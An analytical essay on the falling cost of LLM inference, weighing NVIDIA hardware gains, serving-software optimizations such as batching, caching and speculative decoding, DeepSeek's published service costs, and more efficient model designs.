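NVIDIA increasingly describes its progress in tokens per watt. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), NVIDIA's announcement of early results for Vera Rubin, argues that throughput per megawatt determines the revenue of a data center that cannot get more power. Such a site cannot serve more customers by adding chips, only by getting more tokens from each watt. Doing so also spreads the cost of the building and the grid connection over more tokens.

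SemiAnalysis reports that, running Llama 3.3 70B at 38 tokens per second for each user, an H100 produces about 1,850 tokens per second and a megawatt of H100s about 1.35 million. Each H100 therefore needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment. The same calculation gives 1.7 kilowatts for a B200. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 73,000 H100s or 58,000 B200s, and the B200s would produce 2.8 times as many tokens in total. Per dollar of hourly cost, B200s produce 2.4 times as many tokens, so a site short of power gains slightly more from upgrading than the cost figures suggest.

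Electricity accounts for only about 11 cents of an H100's hourly cost of $1.17, assuming a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The argument therefore depends much more on power being scarce than on its price.

*The 1/W Law* (2026) reaches a similar result by modeling Llama 3.1 70B running on eight chips. It estimates that the H200 produces 2.1 times as many tokens per watt as the H100, and the B200 2.8 times as many, with an uncertainty of about 15% for the newer chips. The H200 draws about the same power as the H100 but has room for 44 long conversations at once, compared with 22 on the H100.

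NVIDIA's own figures for its latest systems are much higher. Koparkar reports that the GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper, the H100's generation, on DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token. NVIDIA ran the Vera Rubin tests itself, using recorded coding sessions from SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results when NVIDIA published them in August 2026. Each "up to" figure applies at the speed where the newer system has its largest advantage, so multiplying 15 by 30 would not give the gain from Hopper to Vera Rubin at any one speed.

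In November NVIDIA reported a smaller gain on the MLCommons test. Serving the open model Kimi K3 at no less than 50 tokens per second for each user, Vera Rubin produced more than 10 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300. The raw figures are useful here:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
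| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The GB300 system was handling one request per chip, so it did hardly any batching and was running at the expensive end of its range. Two years earlier, the H100 had been the chip near its limit, while the GB200 had spare capacity. NVIDIA reports gains of 5× to 10× per kilowatt across three models when the number of requests is equal. MLCommons had verified the GB300 results but not yet those for Vera Rubin.

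### NVIDIA's part in the tests

SemiAnalysis designs and publishes its own benchmark, but it depends on NVIDIA for much of the equipment. Patel and colleagues thank NVIDIA for access to GB300 racks and to servers with every chip it had produced in the previous four years. NVIDIA engineers also helped check and tune the setups for Hopper and Blackwell.

Because NVIDIA helped with both generations, a badly tuned H100 is less likely to explain the gap. The results for Hopper also suggest that it had little left to gain on a single server. The H200's single-server performance did not change in the four months to February 2026, and Patel and colleagues believe it had been close to its theoretical limit all along. Over the same period, the B200's throughput doubled at some speeds as its software matured, so part of Blackwell's measured advantage appeared only after the chips went on sale.

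Expert tuning may still make the results better than an ordinary provider would achieve. The February tests also used random text, fixed prompt lengths and no reuse of stored prompts. Six months later, Quilici and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, called fixed-length tests "an inaccurate way to measure workloads" and added recorded coding sessions to the benchmark. NVIDIA bases its claim of 15× for the GB300 over Hopper on those sessions, so a large gap does not seem to depend on artificial prompts.

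### Smaller models gain less

Models that fit comfortably on older hardware give a fairer test of the chips themselves, and SemiAnalysis has results for two. Llama 3.3 70B is dense, so it has no experts to spread across a rack. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B is a mixture-of-experts model, but its 4-bit weights take up only about 60 GB, so they fit on one H100.

The table compares these results with those for DeepSeek R1. Long prompts have about 8,000 tokens and short ones about 1,000, and answers have about 1,000 tokens in both cases.

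| Chips compared | Model | Prompts | Tokens per second, each user | How many times cheaper on the newer chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and H100 | DeepSeek R1 | Long | 54 to 100 | 7× to 20× |
| GB200 and H100 | gpt-oss 120B | Long | 113 to 159 | 5.1× to 5.6× |
| GB200 and H100 | gpt-oss 120B | Short | 117 to 216 | 4.5× to 7.5× |
| B200 and H100 | gpt-oss 120B | Long | 90 to 197 | 3.8× to 4.5× |
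| B200 and H100 | Llama 3.3 70B | Long | 38 to 78 | 2.4× to 3.0× |
| B200 and H100 | Llama 3.3 70B | Short | 53 to 91 | 3× to 8× |
| B200 and H200 | Llama 3.3 70B | Long | 45 to 76 | About 1.4× |

On gpt-oss 120B with long prompts, SemiAnalysis finds that the GB200 handles about eight times as many tokens per second as the H100 and is about five times cheaper. Most of that advantage remains without the GB200's 72-chip rack. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs H100* puts the eight-chip B200 at about four times cheaper than the H100, and SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* finds that the rack improves on the B200 by only 1.3× to 1.4×. The links between the 72 chips therefore make a large difference only for very large models. Many leading models are that large, so the links still matter for a good part of the market.

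With short prompts, the cost gap between the H100 and newer chips is wider when the H100 is near its maximum speed. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — B200 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, the B200 is three times cheaper at 53 tokens per second and eight times cheaper at 91. At the higher speed, the H100 system handles only about 14 requests at once, while the B200 system handles about 93. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* shows the GB200 NVL72's advantage on that model growing from 4.5× at 117 tokens per second to about 7.5× at 166.

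The last row of the table compares the B200 with the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but enough memory for this model. SemiAnalysis finds that the B200 is only about 1.4 times cheaper per token, because it produces twice as many tokens per second but costs 1.4 times as much per hour. A provider that already ran a 70-billion-parameter model on H200s would have saved much less by moving to B200s than the headline comparisons suggest.

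### From the A100 to the H100

All these results measure what came after the H100. The H100's own cost saving over the A100 is much smaller than NVIDIA's figure of 30×.

NVIDIA (2023) gave a more modest estimate once the chip was on sale. On Llama 2 70B, an H100 summarized news articles 4.6 times as fast as an A100 and cut the total cost of ownership by a factor of three. But the H100 ran NVIDIA's new inference software, TensorRT-LLM, while the A100 ran an unoptimized version of PyTorch, which is general-purpose software. NVIDIA reports that TensorRT-LLM's new scheduling and other optimizations at least double throughput on the H100. If they doubled it here, the chip itself was about 2.3 times as fast and cut the cost by a factor of only about 1.5.

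Patil compared the two chips using the same serving software and requests. The costs below are the lowest each chip reached under heavy load, based on Microsoft Azure's list prices of $3.67 an hour for the A100 and $6.98 for the H100.

| Model and number format | A100, cost per million written tokens | H100, cost per million written tokens | How many times cheaper on the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | $0.35 | $0.31 | 1.1× |
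| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | $0.41 | $0.24 | 1.7× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16-bit | $0.49 | $0.36 | 1.4× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8-bit | $0.36 | $0.21 | 1.7× |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 16-bit | $0.87 | $0.87 | No difference |

The H100 in this test had twice the A100's memory bandwidth but cost almost twice as much per hour, so with 16-bit numbers the higher price offset most of its advantage. With a different serving program, the A100 was slightly cheaper for Llama. The H100 saved more when it used its 8-bit hardware. A provider that chose the better format on each chip would have cut costs by a factor of about 1.5 on Llama and 1.7 on Qwen by switching from the A100 to the H100.

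Azure's list prices may understate the H100's advantage. Erdil assumes $1.50 an hour for the A100 and $2 for the H100, a much smaller difference than Azure's. At those rates, Patil's measurements imply that the H100 was about 1.3 to 2.5 times cheaper. Erdil also finds a modest gain when modeling Llama 3 70B, estimating that each NVIDIA generation up to the H100 raised the speed available at a given cost per token by about 25% and halved the number of chips needed.

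The models Patil tested are small, and the A100s lacked the fast links between chips that the H100s had, so the results may not apply to the largest models. The results also depend on heavy demand. At one request per second, serving Llama in 16-bit form cost about $4 per million tokens on the A100 and $7.60 on the H100, because both chips were mostly idle and the H100 cost more per hour.

Even the most favorable of these figures, 2.5×, amounts to about 1.6× a year over the two years between the chips' releases. Appenzeller's thousandfold price decline covers the three years to November 2024, when the main hardware change was from the A100 to the H100. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the Blackwell-based GB200 began only in that final quarter, so Blackwell's much larger gains can help explain only later price falls.

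## The case that serving software explains the decline

Software can make tokens much cheaper on chips that a provider already has. Patel and colleagues compared the cost of running DeepSeek R1 on GB300 chips with and without a feature called multi-token prediction. At 150 tokens per second for each user, the feature cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11, a factor of 21.

Serving software controls which requests a chip works on at each moment, where it stores their data and how it does the arithmetic. The best-known programs are vLLM and SGLang, which are open source, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. New versions come out almost weekly. An update lowers costs on every chip already in service, whereas a new chip helps only the providers that buy it.

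There is a lot of waste for software to remove. In the earlier example, an H100 serving one user produced tokens for $5 per million, while the same chip with a full batch could in principle produce them for $0.017 per million. A provider needs enough users to fill the batch, but if it has them, software determines how much of this 300-fold gap it can close.

### Keeping the batch full

Early serving programs grouped requests into a batch and ran it until the longest answer was complete. Suppose 64 answers average 200 tokens but the longest has 1,000. The chip reads the weights 1,000 times and generates 12,800 tokens. A batch that stayed full would have produced 64,000 tokens with the same number of reads, so four fifths of the places in the batch go unused.

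Continuous batching avoids this by updating the batch after every token, so a waiting request can immediately take the place of a finished one. *Orca* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Its system had 36.9 times the throughput of NVIDIA's FasterTransformer at the same latency when running a model the size of GPT-3 on A100s. The gap is larger than the empty places alone would explain, because under the old method a new request also had to wait for the whole previous batch to finish.

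Wasted memory also kept batches small. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so early systems reserved enough conversation memory for the longest answer allowed. If a program reserves space for 2,000 tokens and the conversation ends after 500, three quarters of the space stays empty and unavailable to other users. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that existing systems filled only 20% to 38% of this memory with actual data.

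Their program, vLLM, divides the memory into small blocks that each hold a few tokens, such as 16. It assigns a new block only when a conversation needs one, and keeps a table of where each conversation's blocks are. Operating systems manage memory in a similar way. Only the last block of a conversation can be partly empty, so more conversations fit on the chip and each reading of the weights serves more users. Kwon and colleagues measured two to four times the throughput of FasterTransformer and Orca at the same latency.

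### Moving less data and repeating less work

When a model processes a prompt, it compares each token with the others and stores the scores in a table. An 8,000-token prompt produces a table of 64 million scores, which take up 128 megabytes at 16 bits each, and each layer of the model has dozens of these tables. Older code wrote every table to the chip's main memory and read it back several times.

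FlashAttention computes the table in small tiles that fit in the much faster memory on the processor. It keeps running totals, so it never has to write out the full table, and the result is the same apart from rounding. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *FlashAttention* and used it to train the language model GPT-2 up to three times as fast. Training resembles prefill because it processes whole texts at once. During decode, each new token adds only one row of scores, so the original method saves less.

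Prompt caching reuses the stored conversation memory of an earlier prompt that began with the same text, instead of recomputing it. When the chip runs out of memory, the software can move the stored data to the server's ordinary memory and load it back later. Quilici and colleagues report that AMD's serving program, ATOM, reloads the data for 32,000 tokens in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to recompute it.

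How often stored results can be reused depends on the serving software. On one set of recorded coding sessions, ATOM reused stored results for 5.6% of prompt tokens. It found most of the matches but had deleted a small piece of data that it needed to resume from them. After a fix, it reused stored results for 96.45% of prompt tokens. The share that the chip had to compute fell by a factor of about 27, from 94.4% to 3.55%.

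### Dividing the work among many chips

Processing a long prompt takes much longer than writing one token. If the same chips do both, each new prompt delays the other answers in the batch. Providers can avoid these delays by processing prompts on one group of chips and writing answers on another ("disaggregation"). They can then choose the batch size and number of chips that suit each task.

One drawback is that the first group has to send the conversation memory to the second. Patel and colleagues estimate that for DeepSeek R1, this memory is roughly 500 megabytes for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *DistServe* that separating the phases let the same chips handle up to 7.4 times as many requests within set latency limits.

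Software can also spread a model's experts over many chips, which avoids reading duplicate copies of the weights. This method needs a very large number of users because different requests activate different experts, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains. In DeepSeek R1, a batch of 256 requests gives each of the 256 experts in a layer only about eight tokens to process. Giving each expert 64 tokens would take about 2,048 requests.

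Some experts also receive far more tokens than others, and all the chips have to wait for the busiest chip. A load balancer copies the busiest experts onto several chips and places them so that each chip gets a similar amount of work. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a report by the developers of SGLang, found that balancing multiplied throughput by 2.5 for decode and 1.5 for prefill. The developers had arranged the experts using data similar to the test requests. Real traffic changes over time, so the gain in a live service could be smaller.

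They also split each batch in two so that the chips could compute one half while exchanging data for the other. This raised prefill throughput by 27% to 35%. It helped decode only with large batches, and it reduced decode throughput by 27% at 32 tokens per chip.

Together, on 96 H100s, these methods produced 5.2 times as many output tokens per second as a simpler setup that split the model evenly across groups of 16 chips. Prefill was up to 3.3 times as fast. The H100 was already three years old, so this is some of the best evidence that better software can produce large savings on an existing chip. However, many customers would find the service too slow, because each user received only about 10 tokens per second and waited two to five seconds for the first one.

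### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle when the batch is small. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The main model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. With the standard checking rule, the answers are as good as those the main model would write alone.

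If the main model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens, the average yield is:

> tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With speculative decoding, one pass produces about 2.5 tokens instead of one if three tokens are drafted and each has a 70% chance of being accepted. The method made a translation and summarization model two to three times as fast in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023).

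Multi-token prediction builds the drafting into the main model by training extra layers to predict later tokens, so the provider doesn't have to run a second model. The guesses also tend to match the main model's choices better. Patel and colleagues found no significant effect of multi-token prediction on DeepSeek R1's accuracy.

Multi-token prediction probably achieves the 21-fold saving by allowing much larger batches, since a yield of 2.5 tokens per pass can't explain it alone. Without multi-token prediction, the chips have to complete 150 passes per second to give each user 150 tokens per second, which is possible only with a very small batch. At 2.5 tokens per pass, they need only 60 passes per second, so each pass can take longer and serve many more users. Each user receives 150 tokens per second either way, so a 21-fold saving means that each chip serves about 21 times as many users.

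The saving depends heavily on how fast the provider serves each user. In another of their comparisons, which also used 4-bit numbers, multi-token prediction cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, a factor of 4.4. The benefit shrinks with large batches because the arithmetic units have less spare capacity for checking the guessed tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, the guessed tokens can also activate additional experts, whose weights the chip must then read.

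Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that multi-token prediction made results worse at the highest throughputs on AMD's MI355X chips. A provider that already uses very large batches to sell slow, cheap tokens therefore has little to gain from multi-token prediction.

### How much a single chip improves

The clearest way to measure the effect of software is to test the same chip and model again later. NVIDIA did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B on the B200. When the model came out on August 5, 2025, a million tokens cost $0.11 at about 100 tokens per second for each user. By October 9, the cost had fallen to $0.02.

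The results that SemiAnalysis published at the time show only part of this drop. In them, throughput almost doubled, to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. NVIDIA reached 30,000 by adding speculative decoding, spreading the model over more chips and using larger batches than the benchmark tested.

LMSYS published *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* in two parts in 2025. In June, each GB200 generated 7,583 tokens per second when running DeepSeek. In September, each generated 9,087 with 8-bit experts and 13,386 with 4-bit experts and other lower-precision calculations. If the June test used the same number formats as the slower September one, better software raised throughput by a factor of 1.2, and the switch to fewer bits raised it by a further factor of 1.5. The switch also relied on Blackwell's 4-bit hardware.

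SemiAnalysis tracked DeepSeek V4 Pro from its release in April 2026. Shan and colleagues found that at 50 tokens per second per user, the B200's throughput per megawatt rose from 300,000 tokens per second to nearly 500,000 in about six weeks. The chip's power allowance did not change, so the whole gain came from software. The B300's throughput tripled in less than a week, after SGLang's developers combined many small expert calculations into one large operation.

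NVIDIA reports that software cut the cost of running DeepSeek V4 on Blackwell by up to a factor of five in a month. On a GB300 rack, the cost fell from about $0.30 to $0.06 per million tokens, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs*. Part of the improvement on these racks came from dividing the work differently. Engineers spread the model's experts over 16 chips instead of 8 and assigned many more chips to prefill, according to Shan and colleagues.

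Gains are smaller on older chips. In December 2025, vLLM's developers reported that the throughput of a cluster of H200s running DeepSeek had risen from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second per chip. The table lists these results with two from Patel and colleagues.

| Chip and model | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, DeepSeek | June to September 2025 | 1.2× throughput, or 1.8× with fewer bits | LMSYS |
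| B200, gpt-oss 120B | August to October 2025 | Cost from $0.11 to $0.02 | NVIDIA |
| H200 cluster, DeepSeek | Up to December 2025 | 1.5× throughput | vLLM |
| B200, DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2× throughput | Patel and colleagues |
| H200, single server, DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | No change | Patel and colleagues |
| B200, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 1.7× throughput | Shan and colleagues |
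| GB300, DeepSeek V4 | About a month in 2026 | Cost from $0.30 to $0.06 | NVIDIA |

Not all software improvements make tokens cheaper. In *The efficient frontier of LLM inference*, Kiely separates methods that trade speed for throughput, such as changing the batch size, from methods that can improve both, such as speculative decoding. Other work mainly improves speed. In *How I massively improved my AI inference performance without buying new hardware*, Ben Shabat (2026) cut the wait for the first token from 995 to 287 milliseconds on 16 H200s by choosing more carefully which chips handled each request.

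A program called TileRT goes furthest in this direction. Ordinary software runs thousands of small programs on the chip one after another, with a short pause between them. TileRT combines them into one program that runs continuously. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that eight B200s running TileRT served the model GLM-5 at 340 tokens per second, compared with 181 for the fastest earlier result. But the chips could serve only one user at a time and produced fewer tokens per chip than a GB300 system shared by 12 users.

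### Why the fastest gains do not last

The largest improvements in the table came within weeks of a model's release. If the cost of running gpt-oss had kept falling at the pace of its fivefold drop, it would have fallen more than 15,000-fold in a year. These early gains come from fixing the limited number of problems that a new model or chip creates.

AMD's MI355X is an extreme example of gains from software. Shan and colleagues found that its throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro rose more than 100-fold in 26 days, mostly because engineers replaced slow general-purpose code. On the first day, each user received only one or two tokens per second, slower than most people read. No provider would have sold that service, so the 100-fold gain did not cut any customer's costs.

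NVIDIA's software had early problems too. TensorRT-LLM contained code written for models with an internal width of 4,096 values, but DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the error message without fixing the cause, and for more than a week the default settings produced corrupted answers. SemiAnalysis found the fault and wrote the fix.

The single-server H200 setup was probably already close to its theoretical limit, as can happen once software matures, but that limit applied only to the methods in use on one server. On H200s linked across several servers, the vLLM developers still gained almost 50% by speeding up individual calculations and overlapping computation with communication.

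Serving software can contribute to a price decline lasting several years only if it lowers the final cost that models reach after launch. Suppose every new model becomes five times cheaper to serve within two months. If next year's model starts and ends at the same costs as this year's, software has produced a fivefold improvement twice, but serving a mature model costs no less than before.

Continuous batching, paged memory, disaggregation and speculative decoding have all contributed to the decline, because providers can apply them to one model after another. However, multiplying the gains reported in the papers that introduced these methods would greatly overstate their combined effect, because the papers use different models, baselines and latency limits, and some of the methods remove the same waste. Each provider can adopt a method only once, so the decline continues only as long as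 engineers keep finding new methods.

### What DeepSeek's service cost to run

The most detailed public figures from a working service come from DeepSeek, which published data covering 24 hours on February 27 and 28, 2025. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The service processed 608 billion prompt tokens and generated 168 billion. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it ran on an average of about 227 servers with eight chips each, at a cost of $87,072 a day, or $2 per chip per hour.

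Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the average throughput of each server, so the costs of prompt tokens and written tokens can be calculated separately. The figures from LMSYS's H100 test are comparable because its stated cost of $0.20 per million written tokens also implies a price of $2 per chip per hour.

| | DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | LMSYS's test, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
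| Chip | H800 | H100 |
| Written tokens per second, each server | 14,800 | 22,300 |
| Cost per million written tokens | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Prompt tokens per second, each server | 73,700 | 52,300 |
| Cost per million prompt tokens | $0.06 | $0.085 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 20 to 22 | About 10 |

DeepSeek's prompt tokens were cheaper because 56.3% of them came from cached results. Excluding those, each prefill server processed about 32,200 tokens per second, at a cost of about $0.14 per million. If the cached tokens cost almost nothing, caching cut the average cost of a prompt token by a factor of 2.3.

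If DeepSeek had billed every token at R1's list price, it would have earned $562,027 that day, or about 6.5 times the cost of the chips. Its actual revenue was lower, because the figures include people who used its website and app. The costs leave out research, training and staff.

These figures suggest the best-run services can be well ahead of the public benchmarks. DeepSeek's service handled about 2,800 tokens per second per chip, excluding stored tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, which covers tests up to May 2026, lists a peak of 2,965 for the H200, which has more and faster memory, and 1,388 when each user receives 30 tokens per second. The comparison is rough because the mix of prompts and answers differed. But the LMSYS developers also describe their work as reproducing DeepSeek's system, so their fivefold gain came partly from other providers catching up with methods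 DeepSeek already used.

### From benchmarks to working services

Even DeepSeek's live service ran slower than its tests. LMSYS found that prefill was about twice as fast in the company's published test data as in the live service's averages, and decode was about 1.3 times as fast. Tests keep every chip busy with a steady supply of similar requests, while live traffic rises and falls. DeepSeek reduced the cost of idle chips by moving servers to research and training at night.

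Tests with artificial requests can also lead developers to favor the wrong improvements. One change to vLLM for AMD chips raised throughput by 2.3% on requests of fixed length, but Quilici and colleagues explain that variation in caching and scheduling can hide a gain of this size on real coding sessions. A test with fixed lengths could easily have missed a larger gain in SGLang, which used to prepare a new version of some of its code for nearly every new conversation length. Removing this step raised throughput by 27% on recorded coding sessions.

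Speed measurements can also miss serious errors. In one SGLang setup with separate chips for prefill and decode, the software copied stored data to the wrong places, which a test of throughput alone would not have caught. The system answered only 2 of 128 test questions about a long shared text correctly before the fix, and all 128 after it.

Large providers use most of these methods. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several companies that serve open models all separate the two phases and spread experts over many chips. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs DeepSeek R1 in a similar way on large clusters of H20s, a weaker Hopper chip sold in China. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports a throughput of 5,700 written tokens per second per server. In contrast, AMD's ATOM did well in several SemiAnalysis tests but had no production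 users in early 2026.

Much less information is available about how much providers save. NVIDIA reports a gain of up to 20× from four methods combined, including 4-bit numbers, but the customer results it describes are far smaller. The cloud company DigitalOcean increased throughput by 30% for a healthcare service, and the inference provider Baseten got up to 50% more tokens per second on DeepSeek V4 Pro. These customers probably started from software that already included some of the four methods, while NVIDIA's baseline had none of them.

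The leading laboratories rarely publish such figures. In July 2026, OpenAI engineers said they had found a way to halve the cost of running the company's models, according to *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026). OpenAI had been tuning its systems for years, so a saving of that size would mean that software gains continue well after a model's launch.

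## The case that better models explain the decline

Developers can lower the cost of inference by replacing a model with one that needs less computation for the same answer. In the thousandfold price fall that Appenzeller found, Llama 3.2 3B replaced GPT-3 as the cheapest model to reach the same score. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the Llama model has about 3 billion. If the cost of a token is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller model accounts for a factor of about 58. Chips, serving software, number formats and margins together would account for the remaining factor of about 17.

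The model size needed to reach a higher score fell even more. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 142 times fewer, could do the same.

### How active parameters set the arithmetic

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token, and each one requires two operations:

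> operations per token = 2 × active parameters

An H100 rented at $2 an hour can do about 3.6 million trillion 8-bit operations per dollar. Dividing that by the operations per token gives the number of tokens a dollar can buy if arithmetic is the only limit. The table applies this to four models. The newest is Kolibri-1, from the German company Aleph Alpha. Its figures come from DemandSphere, which tracks model releases.

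| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token | Arithmetic cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 350 billion | $0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 billion | $0.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 74 billion | $0.021 |
| Kolibri-1 (2026) | 78.1 billion | 3.46 billion | 6.9 billion | $0.0019 |

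DeepSeek R1 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but needs about an eleventh as much arithmetic. Kolibri-1 needs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-3, and it scores 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

These costs are lower limits because they assume that the chips always run at their full listed speed and leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another. They are most realistic for reading prompts, since the cost of writing responses also depends on the total number of parameters and the batch size.

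### Small models trained on more text

A developer with a fixed training budget can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Erdil (2024) explains in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that developers used to choose the combination that needed the least training computation for a given level of ability. The 2022 "Chinchilla" research showed that this combination used a smaller model and more text than developers had thought.

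Developers then trained small models on far more text than the Chinchilla research recommends. This "overtraining" wastes some training computation, but a developer pays for training once and for serving every time someone uses the model. According to Erdil, demand after the release of GPT-4 made overtraining worthwhile. Llama 3 70B, for example, is the same size as Llama 2 70B but took much more computation to train.

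Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use a standard equation for the trade-off:

> prediction error = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. A developer can compensate for a smaller N with a larger D. But increasing D reduces only the second term, so the error of a model of a given size can't fall below the first term, however long it trains.

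Xiao and colleagues used this equation to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match each of 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They divided each estimate by the open model's actual number of parameters and called the ratio "capability density". A model with 7 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2.

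The highest density of any model doubled about every 3.3 months, so the number of parameters needed for a given score fell about 12× a year. That is close to the 13× yearly fall in cost that Roodman and Bye describe. If the trend continued and cost fell in proportion to model size, better models could explain almost all of the decline.

The actual saving is probably smaller. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference models train on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it on more data. Some of the cost then moves from serving to training. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also depends on their choice of benchmarks, and it has the same contamination problem as the price trends.

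Other evidence also suggests that data-center chips do not explain most of the decline. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. A consumer graphics card has too little memory for a large model, so small models must have caught up with earlier frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing up to $0.10 to run on a competition mathematics test scored about as well as models costing up to $1.00 did three months earlier. Chips do not improve tenfold in three months, although price cuts could have contributed.

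Price cuts can also make a small model look like a larger technical advance than it is. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Luna's 80% price cut to greater efficiency in every layer of the company's systems. If Roodman and Bye's 725-fold example uses the reduced price, this cut, made after the model's launch, accounts for a factor of five.

### Learning from a larger model

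Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The large model can write worked solutions for the small one to learn from. A developer with access to the large model's internals can also train the small model to match the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the finished text because they also show which other tokens were likely.

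Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites distillation as a leading reason small models catch up. Once a frontier model can produce good reasoning, developers can train cheaper models on that reasoning. This could help explain why the cost of reaching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Gundlach and colleagues similarly suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may explain why prices fall faster at high scores.

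It is uncertain how much distillation contributes. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, but neither company has published the details. Xiao and colleagues compared several open models with versions that developers had compressed through distillation or pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. The compressed models were cheaper to run but usually had a lower density than the originals, because they lost ability faster than they lost parameters. That study dates from 2024, before developers widely distilled the long reasoning of the newest models.

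### Mixture-of-experts against dense models

Gundlach and colleagues compared dense and mixture-of-experts models, using open models available in November 2025. For each design, they plotted the lowest error rate on GPQA Diamond available at each cost. Dense models were the better value at the lowest costs, where accuracy was also lowest. Mixture-of-experts models were the best value at many of the moderate and high costs, and their advantage appeared to grow as accuracy rose. The dense models stopped improving at an error rate of about 40%.

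Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each expert has to be above a certain size to be useful, so dividing a small model into experts may not help. A mixture-of-experts model also has to choose experts for each token, balance the load among them and send data between chips. This overhead matters more at a small scale.

The comparison does not show that the mixture-of-experts design caused the difference, because the models using it were often newer and may also have had better training data and methods. Gundlach and colleagues therefore describe the gap as suggestive rather than causal. A fair test would be to train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data with the same methods, then compare what they cost to serve.

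### Storing less for each token

A model's design can also reduce memory traffic. In attention, a model compares each token with earlier ones, which requires the chip to keep conversation memory. In the original design, a model has many attention "heads", and each stores its own results for every token. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of results, so the chip has less to store and read.

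Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads in each of its 126 layers but stores only eight sets of results per layer. Each set has two lists of 128 numbers:

> 126 layers × 8 sets × 2 lists × 128 numbers ≈ 258,000 numbers per token

Llama's stored results for a prompt of 8,000 tokens take up about 4 GB at 16 bits per number. They would take up about 66 GB if every attention head stored its own. DeepSeek R1 saves more memory by storing a compressed version, which Patel and colleagues estimate takes up roughly 500 MB for a prompt of that length, about an eighth of the figure for Llama.

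A saving of this size greatly reduces cost. In the earlier example, 64 long conversations filled the H100's free memory, and tokens cost about $0.21 per million. If the model stored an eighth as much per token, 512 conversations would fit in the same space. Each user would still get 42 tokens per second, but the cost would fall to about $0.026 per million tokens.

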